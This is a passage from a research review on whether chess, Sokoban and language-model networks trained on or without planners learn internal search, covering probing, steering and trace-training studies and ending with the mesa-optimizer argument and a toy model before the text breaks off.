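| | Sacrifice | Quiet move | Probability of the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
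| Both contributions | 3 | 4 | 27% |
| Without look-ahead | 0 | 4 | 2% |
| Half the safety preference | 3 | 2 | 73% |

Removing look-ahead makes the sacrifice much less likely, so an ablation would correctly identify look-ahead as important. But even with look-ahead intact, the network plays the quiet move. Halving the preference for safety changes that choice without affecting look-ahead, as steering did in many of the forgotten puzzles.

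In an ordinary planner, the code guarantees that the result of the search determines the action. A distilled network has no such guarantee, because look-ahead only partly determines its scores. Finding a planning mechanism inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do, and a network that plays a wrong move may still have computed the right one.

With enough simulations, an external search finds the solutions to forgotten puzzles, although it needs more simulations than it would if it took its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer. When the network plays without search, these errors go uncorrected.

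The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they ran the patching and steering experiments only on T82. They have also not explained how the last layers implement the preference for safety.

### Tracing the stronger BT4 network

Other researchers have tried to follow a whole decision instead of testing for one mechanism. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) looked for planning concepts in a Leela network combined with its tree search. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a stronger successor to T82, without tree search.

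The researchers trained a simpler substitute for every attention and feed-forward step. Each substitute has 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any square. Many have a recognizable meaning, such as "an opposing rook covers this square". To trace a move, the researchers removed the active features one at a time and recorded how the move's probability changed. They call the most influential features and their effects on one another the move's pathway.

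The main example is a position where White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. Copying the rook-coverage feature onto h7, as if a black rook defended the square, lowered the probability of the mate to 9.3%. Removing a feature that detects White's pawn on g2 raised it to 90.6%. That pawn is irrelevant to the mate, but it made White's position look secure and shifted the network towards a cautious move. This failure resembles the override in T82 and is rare, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

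Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of the two most likely moves in many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100. In positions where BT4 strongly preferred one move, it averaged 1.63%, or about three. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by an average of 67.1%, and features in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%.

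BT4 therefore computes the scores of its leading candidate moves largely in parallel. An internal search could work this way, evaluating each candidate separately and comparing them at the end, but a network that only added up learned clues for each move would also have separate pathways. The separation also comes partly from the network's design, because the output layer scores each move from its start and end squares. When both moves started from the same square, the overlap rose to 13.7%.

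A few traces do contain look-ahead. In the position with the knight sacrifice on g6, features representing the rook's attack from h4 become active and feed into the score of the knight move, as Jenner and colleagues had found in T82. But these are individual examples, and the overlap figures don't measure how many pathways include future moves.

BT4's accuracy falls gradually as solutions get longer, from 97.0% for mate in two to 89.0%, 77.6% and 70.7% for mate in three, four and five. A fixed limit on look-ahead might have produced a sudden drop. The gradual decline doesn't rule out search, because a network can often find the first move of a long mate without calculating the whole line.

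### Higher skill settings and deeper layers

If stronger play required more steps of internal calculation, we might expect it to depend more on later layers. Litman (2026) tested this in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, using Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. Maia-3 takes an Elo rating as input, so the same weights can imitate a beginner or an expert.

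The version Litman tested has eight layers of 16 attention heads. At each skill setting from 700 to 2,500, Litman removed the heads one at a time and recorded how much a move's score changed. If *m*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the total change from the heads in layer ℓ, the average depth of the computation is

$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

For forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once, this average moved 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper from the lowest setting to the highest. It moved deeper at each of the 18 steps for all four types of piece tested.

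The average depth can increase without any change in the early layers. If layer 2 contributes 2 and layer 5 contributes 1, the average depth is 3. If layer 5's contribution doubles, the average becomes 3.5. Similarly, in Maia-3, a head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every setting, while two later heads that specialize in knight moves became four to eight times as important for knight forks.

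This is weak evidence for internal search. The average also moved deeper for quiet moves and even for blunders, which became less likely as the skill setting rose. Mates in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts, although a longer mate should need more look-ahead. More specialized pattern recognition would explain the results at least as well. Maia-3 also learned from human games instead of a planner, so its results can't show what distillation preserves.

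### What would count as evidence of search

Cruz's two-line experiment and Lin and colleagues' separate pathways bear most directly on internal search, because they suggest that Leela networks develop more than one candidate move within a single forward pass. The single-line experiments establish look-ahead, and the forgotten puzzles show that other influences can override its result. Nobody has yet shown that a network scores each candidate by evaluating the position it leads to.

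T82 has 15 layers, so it can move information between squares only 15 times before producing its output. It therefore can't run hundreds of simulations one after another as MCTS does. Any internal search would have to explore a few lines in parallel, each to a limited depth.

An experiment could settle whether the network searches or adds up clues by testing how it handles the opponent's choice of reply. Suppose a candidate move allows two replies, and researchers have found where the network represents the player's prospects after each. A search should judge the move by the worse of the two prospects, because the opponent will choose the reply that leads to it, whereas adding up clues would produce something closer to their average.

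| Prospects after X | Prospects after Y | Value according to a search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Researchers could patch these internal evaluations one at a time. If the network searches, improving the prospects after X alone should not affect how attractive the move is, while improving both should make it much more attractive. The same should hold for at least two candidate moves, and the network should switch between them when the order of their values reverses. The positions would have to differ from those in the training games, because a network could have memorized the right answer for familiar ones.

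A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the network might store its evaluations in a form that the researchers missed, or compute them correctly and then override them. Comparing networks with different numbers of layers would also help. If the networks search, deeper ones should solve longer lines even when the patterns are equally rare. Ruoss and colleagues found little benefit from extra layers in their chess networks, but they measured accuracy across all puzzles without separating long lines from short ones.

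A more direct test would be to give the same network extra time in a difficult position and see whether it finds a better move. A pass through T82 always uses 15 layers, so this test requires a recurrent network, which can apply the same layers repeatedly before it acts.

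## A Sokoban agent that learned to plan without a planner to copy

The chess networks in the previous section learned from a search, so any look-ahead inside them might come from that search. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on the puzzle game Sokoban without any planner to copy. Later researchers found plans inside networks of this kind, so a network can learn to plan without imitating a search. Because the network is recurrent, researchers can also give it extra time before it acts.

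### A puzzle without an undo

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls, floor, boxes and target squares. The player moves up, down, left or right and pushes a box by walking into it. The goal is to get every box onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box on the wrong target can seal off part of the level. One bad push can make a level unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves.

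The training set contains 900,000 computer-generated levels, each with four boxes and four targets in an area of eight by eight squares. New levels have new layouts, so memorized solutions help little. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, placing a box on a target adds 1, and finishing the level adds 10. A short-sighted player can therefore earn 1 by pushing a box onto a target even when that push makes the level impossible to finish.

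### The DRC agent

The network is called DRC, for deep repeated ConvLSTM. Its memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers keeps 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per square. Small filters update the numbers on each square from those on the neighboring squares. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, making nine rounds of updates, and carries its memory over to the next move.

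Guez and colleagues trained a Sokoban agent by model-free reinforcement learning, which gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. After a billion steps of experience, the network solved 99% of new levels. Three networks with built-in planning procedures solved between 56% and 84%.

They then forced the trained network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, which improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. They treated this benefit from extra time as a behavioral sign of planning. The improvement suggests planning, but any computation that works in stages could benefit from extra time, whether or not it compares alternatives.

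Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that in levels the network solved only after six stationary steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without those steps. The network also often walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. Six stationary steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of stationary steps, the network then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The circles therefore seem to help mainly by giving the network more time to compute.

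### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They trained linear probes to read two things from the network's memory of each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and if so from which direction
- whether a box will be pushed off the square again, and if so in which direction

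They scored the probes by F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect probe. For box pushes, a probe given only the 32 numbers for one square in the second layer had an average F1 of about 0.93, compared with about 0.25 for a probe given the contents of the same square on the board. Most of the information must therefore come from the network's computation.

The probes' outputs for all the squares form a map of the routes that the agent and the boxes will follow. Over successive rounds of updates, routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they meet. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which looks for a path from both ends. Growing routes from both ends suits a network whose filters mostly pass information between neighboring squares, because each end has to extend only half the distance.

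Some routes also change before the agent acts. In one level, the map first shows two boxes going to the same target, then shows one of them going to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, a new route formed around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes kept the old route. These are selected examples in handmade levels, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

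A more systematic test used levels with a box and a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent needed no extra time to solve at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor, but it needed three stationary steps to solve at least half of those with a 14-square corridor. In the examples the researchers examined, a route grew back from the far end during these steps, and the plan for the first box changed once the route reached the entrance, which links the benefit of extra time to the growth of a plan.

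### Changing the plan

To check that the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without edits, the agent took the short option. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added random patterns of similar size.

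| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe patterns | Agent's path: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random patterns varied widely between repetitions, so the clearest evidence comes from the agent's path and from the box's route in the last layer. Edits can also help the agent by supplying part of a plan that it would otherwise need extra time to produce. It solved none of another 200 corridor levels without extra time, but it solved some after an edit marked the corridor entrance as a square it would step onto.

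The plans also appear at about the same stage of training as the benefit from extra time. Bush and colleagues tested the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The more accurately probes could decode its plans, the more extra levels it solved when given five stationary steps. Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the edits.

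### Filters that build a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the 2024 study, examined the network's weights directly in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that many individual channels have a simple meaning. In a "push right" channel, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Of the 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the plan. Erasing what these 59 had stored from the previous step lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

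The filters that connect these channels build the routes. Some mark the first squares next to boxes and targets. Others extend a route in a straight line. One set of these copies a "push right" value to the square on the right and another copies it to the left, so routes can grow from either end. Weaker filters let a route turn. Since these filters encode where a push moves a box, they amount to part of a model of the game, although the training was model-free.

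At each square, the values for different directions also suppress one another, so the strongest usually dominates. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along the route.

In a toy version of how this replaces a blocked path, a route growing back from a target reaches a junction where it can go straight, with a value of 1, or turn, with a value of 0.5. One square past the junction on the straight path is a wall, whose value becomes −2 when the route reaches it and then stays at −2. When a square's value turns negative, the filters add that value once, at the next step, to the square before it.

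| Step | Going straight at the junction | Next square | Wall | Turning at the junction | Stronger direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Straight |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Straight |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | Straight |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | Straight |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | Turn |

The route extends to the wall by step 3. The negative value then spreads back, lowering the next square to 1 − 2 = −1 and the straight option at the junction to 1 − 1 = 0. Turning is now the stronger option, so the route continues that way. The agent needs no separate procedure to store the junction and return to it.

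Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) observed the same sequence in a larger level. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the old route remained and ran through the wall. They repeated this edit in cases from 512 levels where a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant pushes, but in only 48.9% in the channels for near-future pushes, where negative values also have other functions. Four other networks, trained separately, developed similar channels and filters.

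The mechanism also explains why the network, trained on 10-by-10 grids (including the outer walls), could not solve zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15. Path values fade with distance. Multiplying the filters that maintain the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25.

### Does it search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best. They could not find separate values for competing plans, and the extra time a level needed had little relation to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. The 2025 paper found more of the missing parts and calls the network a mesa-optimizer.

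There is good evidence that the agent represents candidates and selects among them, at least when the candidates are single routes. In a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target, both appear in the channels at once, and one soon suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the filters through which the two directions compete, both routes remained.

These candidates are routes for one box, but solving a level also requires making the pushes in the right order. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how the network switches between boxes. This is a large gap, because following a correct route at the wrong time can make a level unsolvable, as in the corridor levels.

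The network's evaluation of routes is more limited. Obstacles weaken a route, so the network tests whether a route is possible, but it doesn't seem to calculate how good each possible route is. In one experiment, researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left to build and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. In normal play, the network usually chooses shorter routes because it finishes building them first, not because it compares their lengths.

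This also makes it hard to identify an explicit objective. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) regard the path values as a learned value function, since they spread back from targets and obstacles much as estimates of future reward would. But the training reward includes a penalty for every step, which the path values leave out. A separate output estimates future reward, but the 2024 study found no sign that the network uses it to compare plans.

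Local rules can improve an answer without calculating its score. The steering network in the section on MPC, for example, repeatedly adjusts its command in ways that lower a cost it never computes. The Sokoban network may work similarly, with filters that tend to produce good routes but no number that measures the quality of the whole plan. If so, whether it meets the definition of a mesa-optimizer depends on whether path values count as an explicitly represented objective. The case that it searches is stronger, because it holds competing routes and chooses between them.

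### Repeated steps and a single pass

A network without memory can also form a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet, a convolutional network that processes each board in a single pass, by the same reinforcement learning method. A probe predicted the directions of its future box pushes with an F1 of 0.845, close to the 0.864 for the DRC on a harder set of levels. The ResNet's plan improves through its early and middle layers, but the network has to start a new plan at every move, so it can't benefit from standing still.

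After two billion steps of training, it also solved fewer medium-difficulty levels than the DRC (59.4% compared with 76.6%), despite having more than twice as many parameters. The networks differ in other ways too, but memory gives the DRC an obvious advantage on levels that need more computation than one move allows.

Reusing the same layers within a move seems less important. Guez and colleagues compared the standard DRC with a version that runs nine different layers once per move. Both perform nine rounds of updates per move and keep their memory between moves. Trained on medium-difficulty levels, the nine-layer version learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94%, compared with 91.5% for the standard one.

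These results make it plausible that a network like T82 could build a plan across its 15 layers, but they don't show whether copying a search makes this more or less likely. A direct test would train the same network with and without a search to copy and compare what it learns. Guez and colleagues also trained DRC networks to imitate an expert policy, but used them only to compare how well networks of different sizes generalize. Applying Bush and colleagues' probes and edits to a DRC trained to imitate a tree search would show whether it forms the same kind of plan.

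## Language models trained on the results or the steps of search

A language model can write its plans out as text, whereas the Sokoban agent's plans were numbers in its memory that researchers needed probes to read. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) per pass through the network, and each pass takes everything written so far as input. Most students in the earlier sections trained only on a planner's results, such as its chosen action or its visit counts. A language model can also train on the steps that led to the result, including the failed ones, and then search in its own output.

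### One puzzle, two training examples

In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. Suppose the numbers are 2, 5 and 6 and the target is 16. A simple search program tries a first step, tries ways to continue from it, and goes back if none works. A training example can contain either the result of this search or its steps.

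| Training example | Text the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 5 × 2 = 10. 10 + 6 = 16. |
| Search trace | 6 + 5 = 11, leaving 11 and 2. 11 + 2 = 13, no. 11 − 2 = 9, no. 11 × 2 = 22, no. 11 ÷ 2 = 5.5, no. Back to 2, 5, 6. 6 × 5 = 30, leaving 30 and 2. 30 + 2 = 32, no. 30 − 2 = 28, no. 30 × 2 = 60, no. 30 ÷ 2 = 15, no. Back to 2, 5, 6. 5 × 2 = 10, leaving 10 and 6. 10 + 6 = 16, yes. |

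A model trained on answers has to begin with "5 × 2", although nothing it has written so far favors that step over 6 + 5. Any search behind the choice either was finished by the end of training or takes place inside the network, as it might in Leela. A model trained on traces can recover from a bad first step because it has also learned to test the result and go back. It generates candidates, evaluates them and selects one in the text it writes at run time, which takes twelve calculations instead of two.

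### From procedure cloning to Stream of Search

*Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022) introduced the idea for agents that navigate, handle objects and play games. When the expert is an algorithm, its intermediate results are available as well as its actions. Procedure cloning trains a model to predict those results in sequence and then the action. According to *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the imitated procedures included MCTS and breadth-first search, which explores all short paths before longer ones. Procedure cloning worked much better in new environments than improved versions of behaviour cloning, but it took more computation.

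Two projects in 2024 applied this to longer searches. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar et al., 2024) used A\* as the teacher for mazes and Sokoban. A\* always explores next the position with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. The researchers logged every position A\* found or explored, with both costs, and trained transformers to write the log followed by the plan.

The researchers then shortened the logs. The model wrote 32 solutions to each training puzzle, and they kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan if it was shorter than the existing example. They retrained the model on the resulting examples and repeated the process three times. This resembles expert iteration, with repeated sampling in place of tree search. The final model, Searchformer, solved 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles optimally, with logs on average 26.8% shorter than A\*'s.

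| Sokoban model | Parameters | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 45 million | 86.8% |
| A\* traces | 45 million | 90.8% |
| Searchformer | 45 million | 93.7% |
| Answers only | 757 million | 92.2% |

In Sokoban, a much larger network trained only on answers did nearly as well as one trained on search traces, so the traces mainly reduced the number of parameters and the amount of training data needed. The last two results are too close to rank with only 200 test puzzles.

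Gandhi and colleagues trained language models on Countdown with four numbers. Their teachers were 12 versions of breadth-first and depth-first search, guided by simple rules of thumb. These searches solved only about 57% of the training problems, and the researchers kept the failures in the data. The model trained on search traces solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for a model trained on perfect solutions, even though the trace model saw only 285,000 correct solutions and the other model saw 500,000. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the trace models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the 12 teachers could solve.

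### Paying for search in tokens

A written search can become very long. Gandhi and colleagues used problems with four numbers partly because a trace for five numbers can reach 60,000 tokens, far beyond their model's limit of 4,096. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) points out that they also had to use searches that skip many possibilities, which shortened the traces but made the teachers weaker.

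Long texts also require more computation per token. A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a text of *n* tokens requires about *n*²/2 comparisons. One trace of 4,000 tokens requires about 8 million. Forty separate answers of 100 tokens contain the same total number of tokens but require only about 200,000 comparisons.

A fair comparison should therefore let the model trained on solutions try many times. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on Countdown and hard Sudoku puzzles. One model learned from the traces of a depth-first search and wrote a single long search. The other learned only from solutions and generated many answers, and a puzzle counted as solved if any answer was correct. With equal computation at run time, the model trained on solutions did better on Countdown, and the model trained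 on traces did better on Sudoku.

The Countdown result reverses Gandhi and colleagues' finding on almost the same task, because their comparison didn't equalize computation. Sampling many answers and keeping a correct one is itself a search at run time, so the result doesn't show that the answer model can do without search. This search works well for Countdown and Sudoku, where answers are trivial to check, but for many problems there is no easy way to check an answer.

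Qin and colleagues link the difference between the games to the depth of the search. A Countdown solution with four numbers takes three steps, while a Sudoku puzzle with about 20 digits filled in has about 60 left to fill. One wrong digit makes a sampled Sudoku answer wrong, but a model that writes out a search trace can go back and correct the digit.

In Countdown, the trace model was also limited by its teacher, a depth-first search. It solved much the same puzzles as the search and made similar mistakes. Making the network larger didn't help, although larger answer models kept improving. When the researchers left one step of the search out of the training traces, so that the network had to do that step internally, the trace model roughly matched the answer model. This result and Searchformer's shorter traces suggest that part of a written search can move into the weights, leaving fewer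 tokens to generate at run time.

After reinforcement learning, the Countdown trace model solved nearly 70% of test puzzles with its longest traces, although the search it had learned from solved only 57%. The answer model became much better on its first try, solving just over 40%, but its answers became so similar that further samples added little. Training had concentrated its probability on solutions it could already find by sampling, much as self-play did for near misses in Leela.

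Search written out as text can also be adjustable. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to track the board, list legal moves and estimate their values in chess and three other games. They then added search in two ways. In one, an ordinary MCTS program called the model and reached grandmaster level in chess while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. In the other, the model learned to write out a small tree and choose a move from it in a single response. The prompt sets the tree's depth and breadth, and the model plays better with a larger tree. In one chess position, the model's direct evaluation favored the wrong queen move, while the written search found the only winning one.

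### Self-Play Search Distillation

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) distinguishes between running MCTS while a language model answers, which leaves its weights unchanged, and running it beforehand to produce training data. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) run the search beforehand in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* and test whether what a model learns from board games carries over to new games and to mathematics.

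The teachers are four game-playing programs, one each for Connect Four, the domino game Domineering, a simplified Othello and a small game called Tic-Tac-Chess. Each was trained by self-play with EfficientZero, a method descended from MuZero. A data-generation program starts each game with up to eight random moves, and the teacher then plays both sides, running 50 MCTS simulations per move. For each recorded position, the data-generation program stores the chosen move, visit counts, estimated values and some continuations. It then replays the stored moves under the game's rules and discards any data that fails this check.

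Another program turns each record into a short explanation of the chosen move, with at most one alternative (the most visited) and at most one reply by the opponent. It compares the two moves only if the chosen one had a search value at least 0.05 higher or led to a better final result in the search. The text never includes the visit counts or values. In one Connect Four example, the explanation recommends column 4 over the "tempting" column 7 and adds that a reply in column 1 doesn't end the game, which is no reason to prefer column 4. The student therefore gets more than an answer but far less than a search trace. A fifth of the 15,600 examples are questions about the position itself, such as whether a move is legal.

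The researchers tried two ways of training on this material. Ordinary supervised training makes the student reproduce the explanations. In self-distillation, the student writes its own response *y* to a position *x*. A frozen copy of the model, which also sees the explanation *e*, then reads that response and gives its own probabilities for every next token. The student learns to match them by minimizing

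$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x,e,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where *q* is the frozen copy, *p* is the student and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the response before token *t*. As in DAgger, the student gets corrections in situations that it produced itself. As in guided policy search, the teacher has privileged information. The formula is the forward KL, but the paper's list of settings marks a blend of both directions as the one used in the main experiments. In a separate test, forward KL alone made training collapse.

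As a control, the researchers repeated the self-distillation with moves and explanations from a simple rule-based player that does no search. The table gives win rates on 15 games not in the training data. Qwen3-8B can write out long reasoning before it answers, and the researchers tested it with this feature on and off.

| Student | Before training | Supervised training | Self-distillation, rule-based teacher | Self-distillation, search teacher |
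|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15% | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 45% | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 53.7% | 16.4% | 55.8% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The smallest model also improved at mathematics, although its training data contained only games. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6 with the search teacher and to 33.9 with the rule-based teacher, so most of the gain didn't depend on search. Some of the gain may come from practice at reading a problem carefully and answering in the required form. The other students' averages changed by between −0.3 and 3.1 points with the search teacher.

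The win rates are less certain. For three of the four students, they are all multiples of 5%, which would fit tests of only 20 games. If so, the search teacher's lead of 45% to 35% is only two games. Supervised training badly damaged Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, which then produced a legal move in only 30.6% of attempts.

None of the trained students uses tree search at run time, and the researchers didn't test one with tree search added, so the gap between planner and policy is unknown. The nearest comparison is between the same model with and without written reasoning. Self-distillation from search raised Qwen3-8B's win rate from 53.7% to 62.7% with reasoning and from 45% to 55% without it. These gains are similar, so training doesn't seem to have replaced what the model gains by reasoning in text.

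Molfetta and colleagues also compared the students' moves with a fresh search by the teacher. Wins were most common where the chosen moves were rated highly by the search and matched its own choices. They interpret this as a sign that the student has learned the search's preferences. But the same pattern appeared in commercial models without this training, and any strong player will often choose the same moves as a good search.

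### When the written steps don't decide the answer

A written search is easier to inspect than the Sokoban agent's memory, and a program can check it line by line. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) presents such a checker for models that solve 30-by-30 mazes by writing out A\* traces. The checker replays each trace and marks it invalid at the first illegal step, such as exploring a wall.

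Many correct answers followed invalid traces. In mazes harder than any in training, only 51.8% of the correct plans followed a valid trace. The researchers then trained a model on shuffled data that paired each maze and its correct plan with the trace of an unrelated maze.

| Training data | Correct plans |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.0% |
| Correct A\* traces | 79.9% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% |

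The model trained on mismatched traces never wrote a valid trace, but it did at least as well as the model trained on correct traces. On cave-like mazes, 89.1% of its plans were correct, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the score of the model trained on correct traces to 89.1% as well, but the share of its correct plans that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

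Traces clearly helped these models, but apparently not by recording a search of the maze in front of them. Extra tokens may help because each one gives the network another pass in which to compute, whatever the token means. If so, an improvement from longer written searches, like the one Schultz and colleagues found, does not by itself show that the model uses their content. A network can learn to exploit the structure of a simple maze in other ways, so the maze result may not extend to tasks such as Sudoku, where the text records guesses that may need to be undone.

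Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied general-purpose reasoning models that had not been trained specifically on a planner's traces. The models played four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, and another language model converted their written reasoning into search trees. Models that considered more moves won more often, and a single model won more often when it had a larger reasoning budget.

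The researchers then tried to predict each move from its tree. One formula used the whole tree and assumed the best play by both sides. Another ignored everything beyond the position right after each candidate move. The second formula predicted better for every model tested. When only one of the two was right, it was the second 1,236 times and the first 512 times.

To test cause and effect, the researchers deleted parts of three models' reasoning, always including the concluding paragraphs, and had each model choose again.

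| Text about the chosen move that remained | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Its immediate consequences only | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| Immediate consequences and deeper look-ahead | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The written reasoning affected the choice of move, but the deeper look-ahead made almost no difference. A paragraph about immediate consequences may sometimes include a conclusion from deeper analysis nearby, which would make the deeper analysis seem less influential than it was. The prediction test avoids this problem and gave the same result. Both tests used the same game, so models may make more use of deep look-ahead elsewhere. In this game, though, a reader who assumed the move was based on the whole written tree would usually have overestimated how far ahead the model looked.

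## Whether a distilled planner is a mesa-optimizer

The Sokoban agent developed competing routes without a planner to copy. In the Leela chess networks, which were trained to copy a planner, researchers have found look-ahead but not a full search. These experiments leave open whether distilling a planner makes internal search more likely. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave a theoretical account of when training should produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for outputs that score well on an internal objective. Most of their argument, which concerns machine learning in general, applies to a student that learns from a planner.

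### When learned search pays

The argument assumes that good performance requires some minimum amount of optimization. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. If only one policy in 1,024 solves a task, finding it takes ten bits. Training can supply all ten by finding weights that produce the right policy, or the trained network can supply some of them by comparing actions at run time. The trade-off between training compute and search compute that Jones measured in Hex supports this assumption, although the search there was ordinary code outside the network.

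Developers usually spend far more computation on training a network than on running it, so most of the optimization can normally happen during training and leave behind a set of well-tuned rules. Such rules are enough for tic-tac-toe. But as in Jones's explanation of the Hex results, training has to cover every task, while search can focus on the present one, so search looks more useful when the tasks differ more.

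A preference for compact solutions has a similar effect. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a short program that finds a path through any maze. If training favors short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce the program even when the training data contain only one maze. Similarly, the spring-and-mass controller in the section on MPC has a large table of regions, while the planner behind it needs only a model, a cost function and an optimization routine.

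Whether a distilled planner searches also depends on the network's design. A table that learns each answer separately can never search. A large network with memory is more likely to, because it can store intermediate results and continue from them later. Hubinger and colleagues also thought that a network able to play chess well by itself would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Chess networks now play well in a single pass, but it is still unclear whether they have learned such a search.

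### A toy model

Hubinger and colleagues sketch the argument about diverse tasks in a formula. Training has *P* bits of optimization to spend on *N* tasks. It can use some of them, *f*(*x*), to build a network that applies *x* bits of its own search to whatever task it faces. The rest go into tuning, which the model divides equally among the tasks. The best choice is

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x \quad\text{subject to}\quad P-f(x)\ge 0$$

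The paper does not specify *f*. Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², so that each further bit of search is harder to build than the last. The total is greatest where its derivative, 1 − 2*x*/*N*, is zero, which is at *x* = *N*/2, or 5 for ten tasks. Building this search uses 25 bits, leaving 97.5 bits of tuning per task and a total of 102.5. Training that put everything into tuning would reach 100, so the search adds only 2.5 bits per task.

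With 100 tasks, *N*/2 is 50, but that search would require 2,500 bits and only 1,000 are available. The limit is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. At that limit, training uses all 1,000 bits to build the search, leaving none for tuning.

| Tasks | Bits from learned search | Bits from tuning, per task | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 30 | 15 | 25.8 | 40.8 | 33.3 |
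| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 1 |

These numbers don't account for the computation that search requires. Choosing the best of 32 options supplies five bits, but supplying 31.6 bits means choosing the best of about three billion. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the network's computing power limits *x*. If the network could compare only 32 options, search would supply 5 of the 14.75 bits with 100 tasks, or about a third.

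### How much the tasks share

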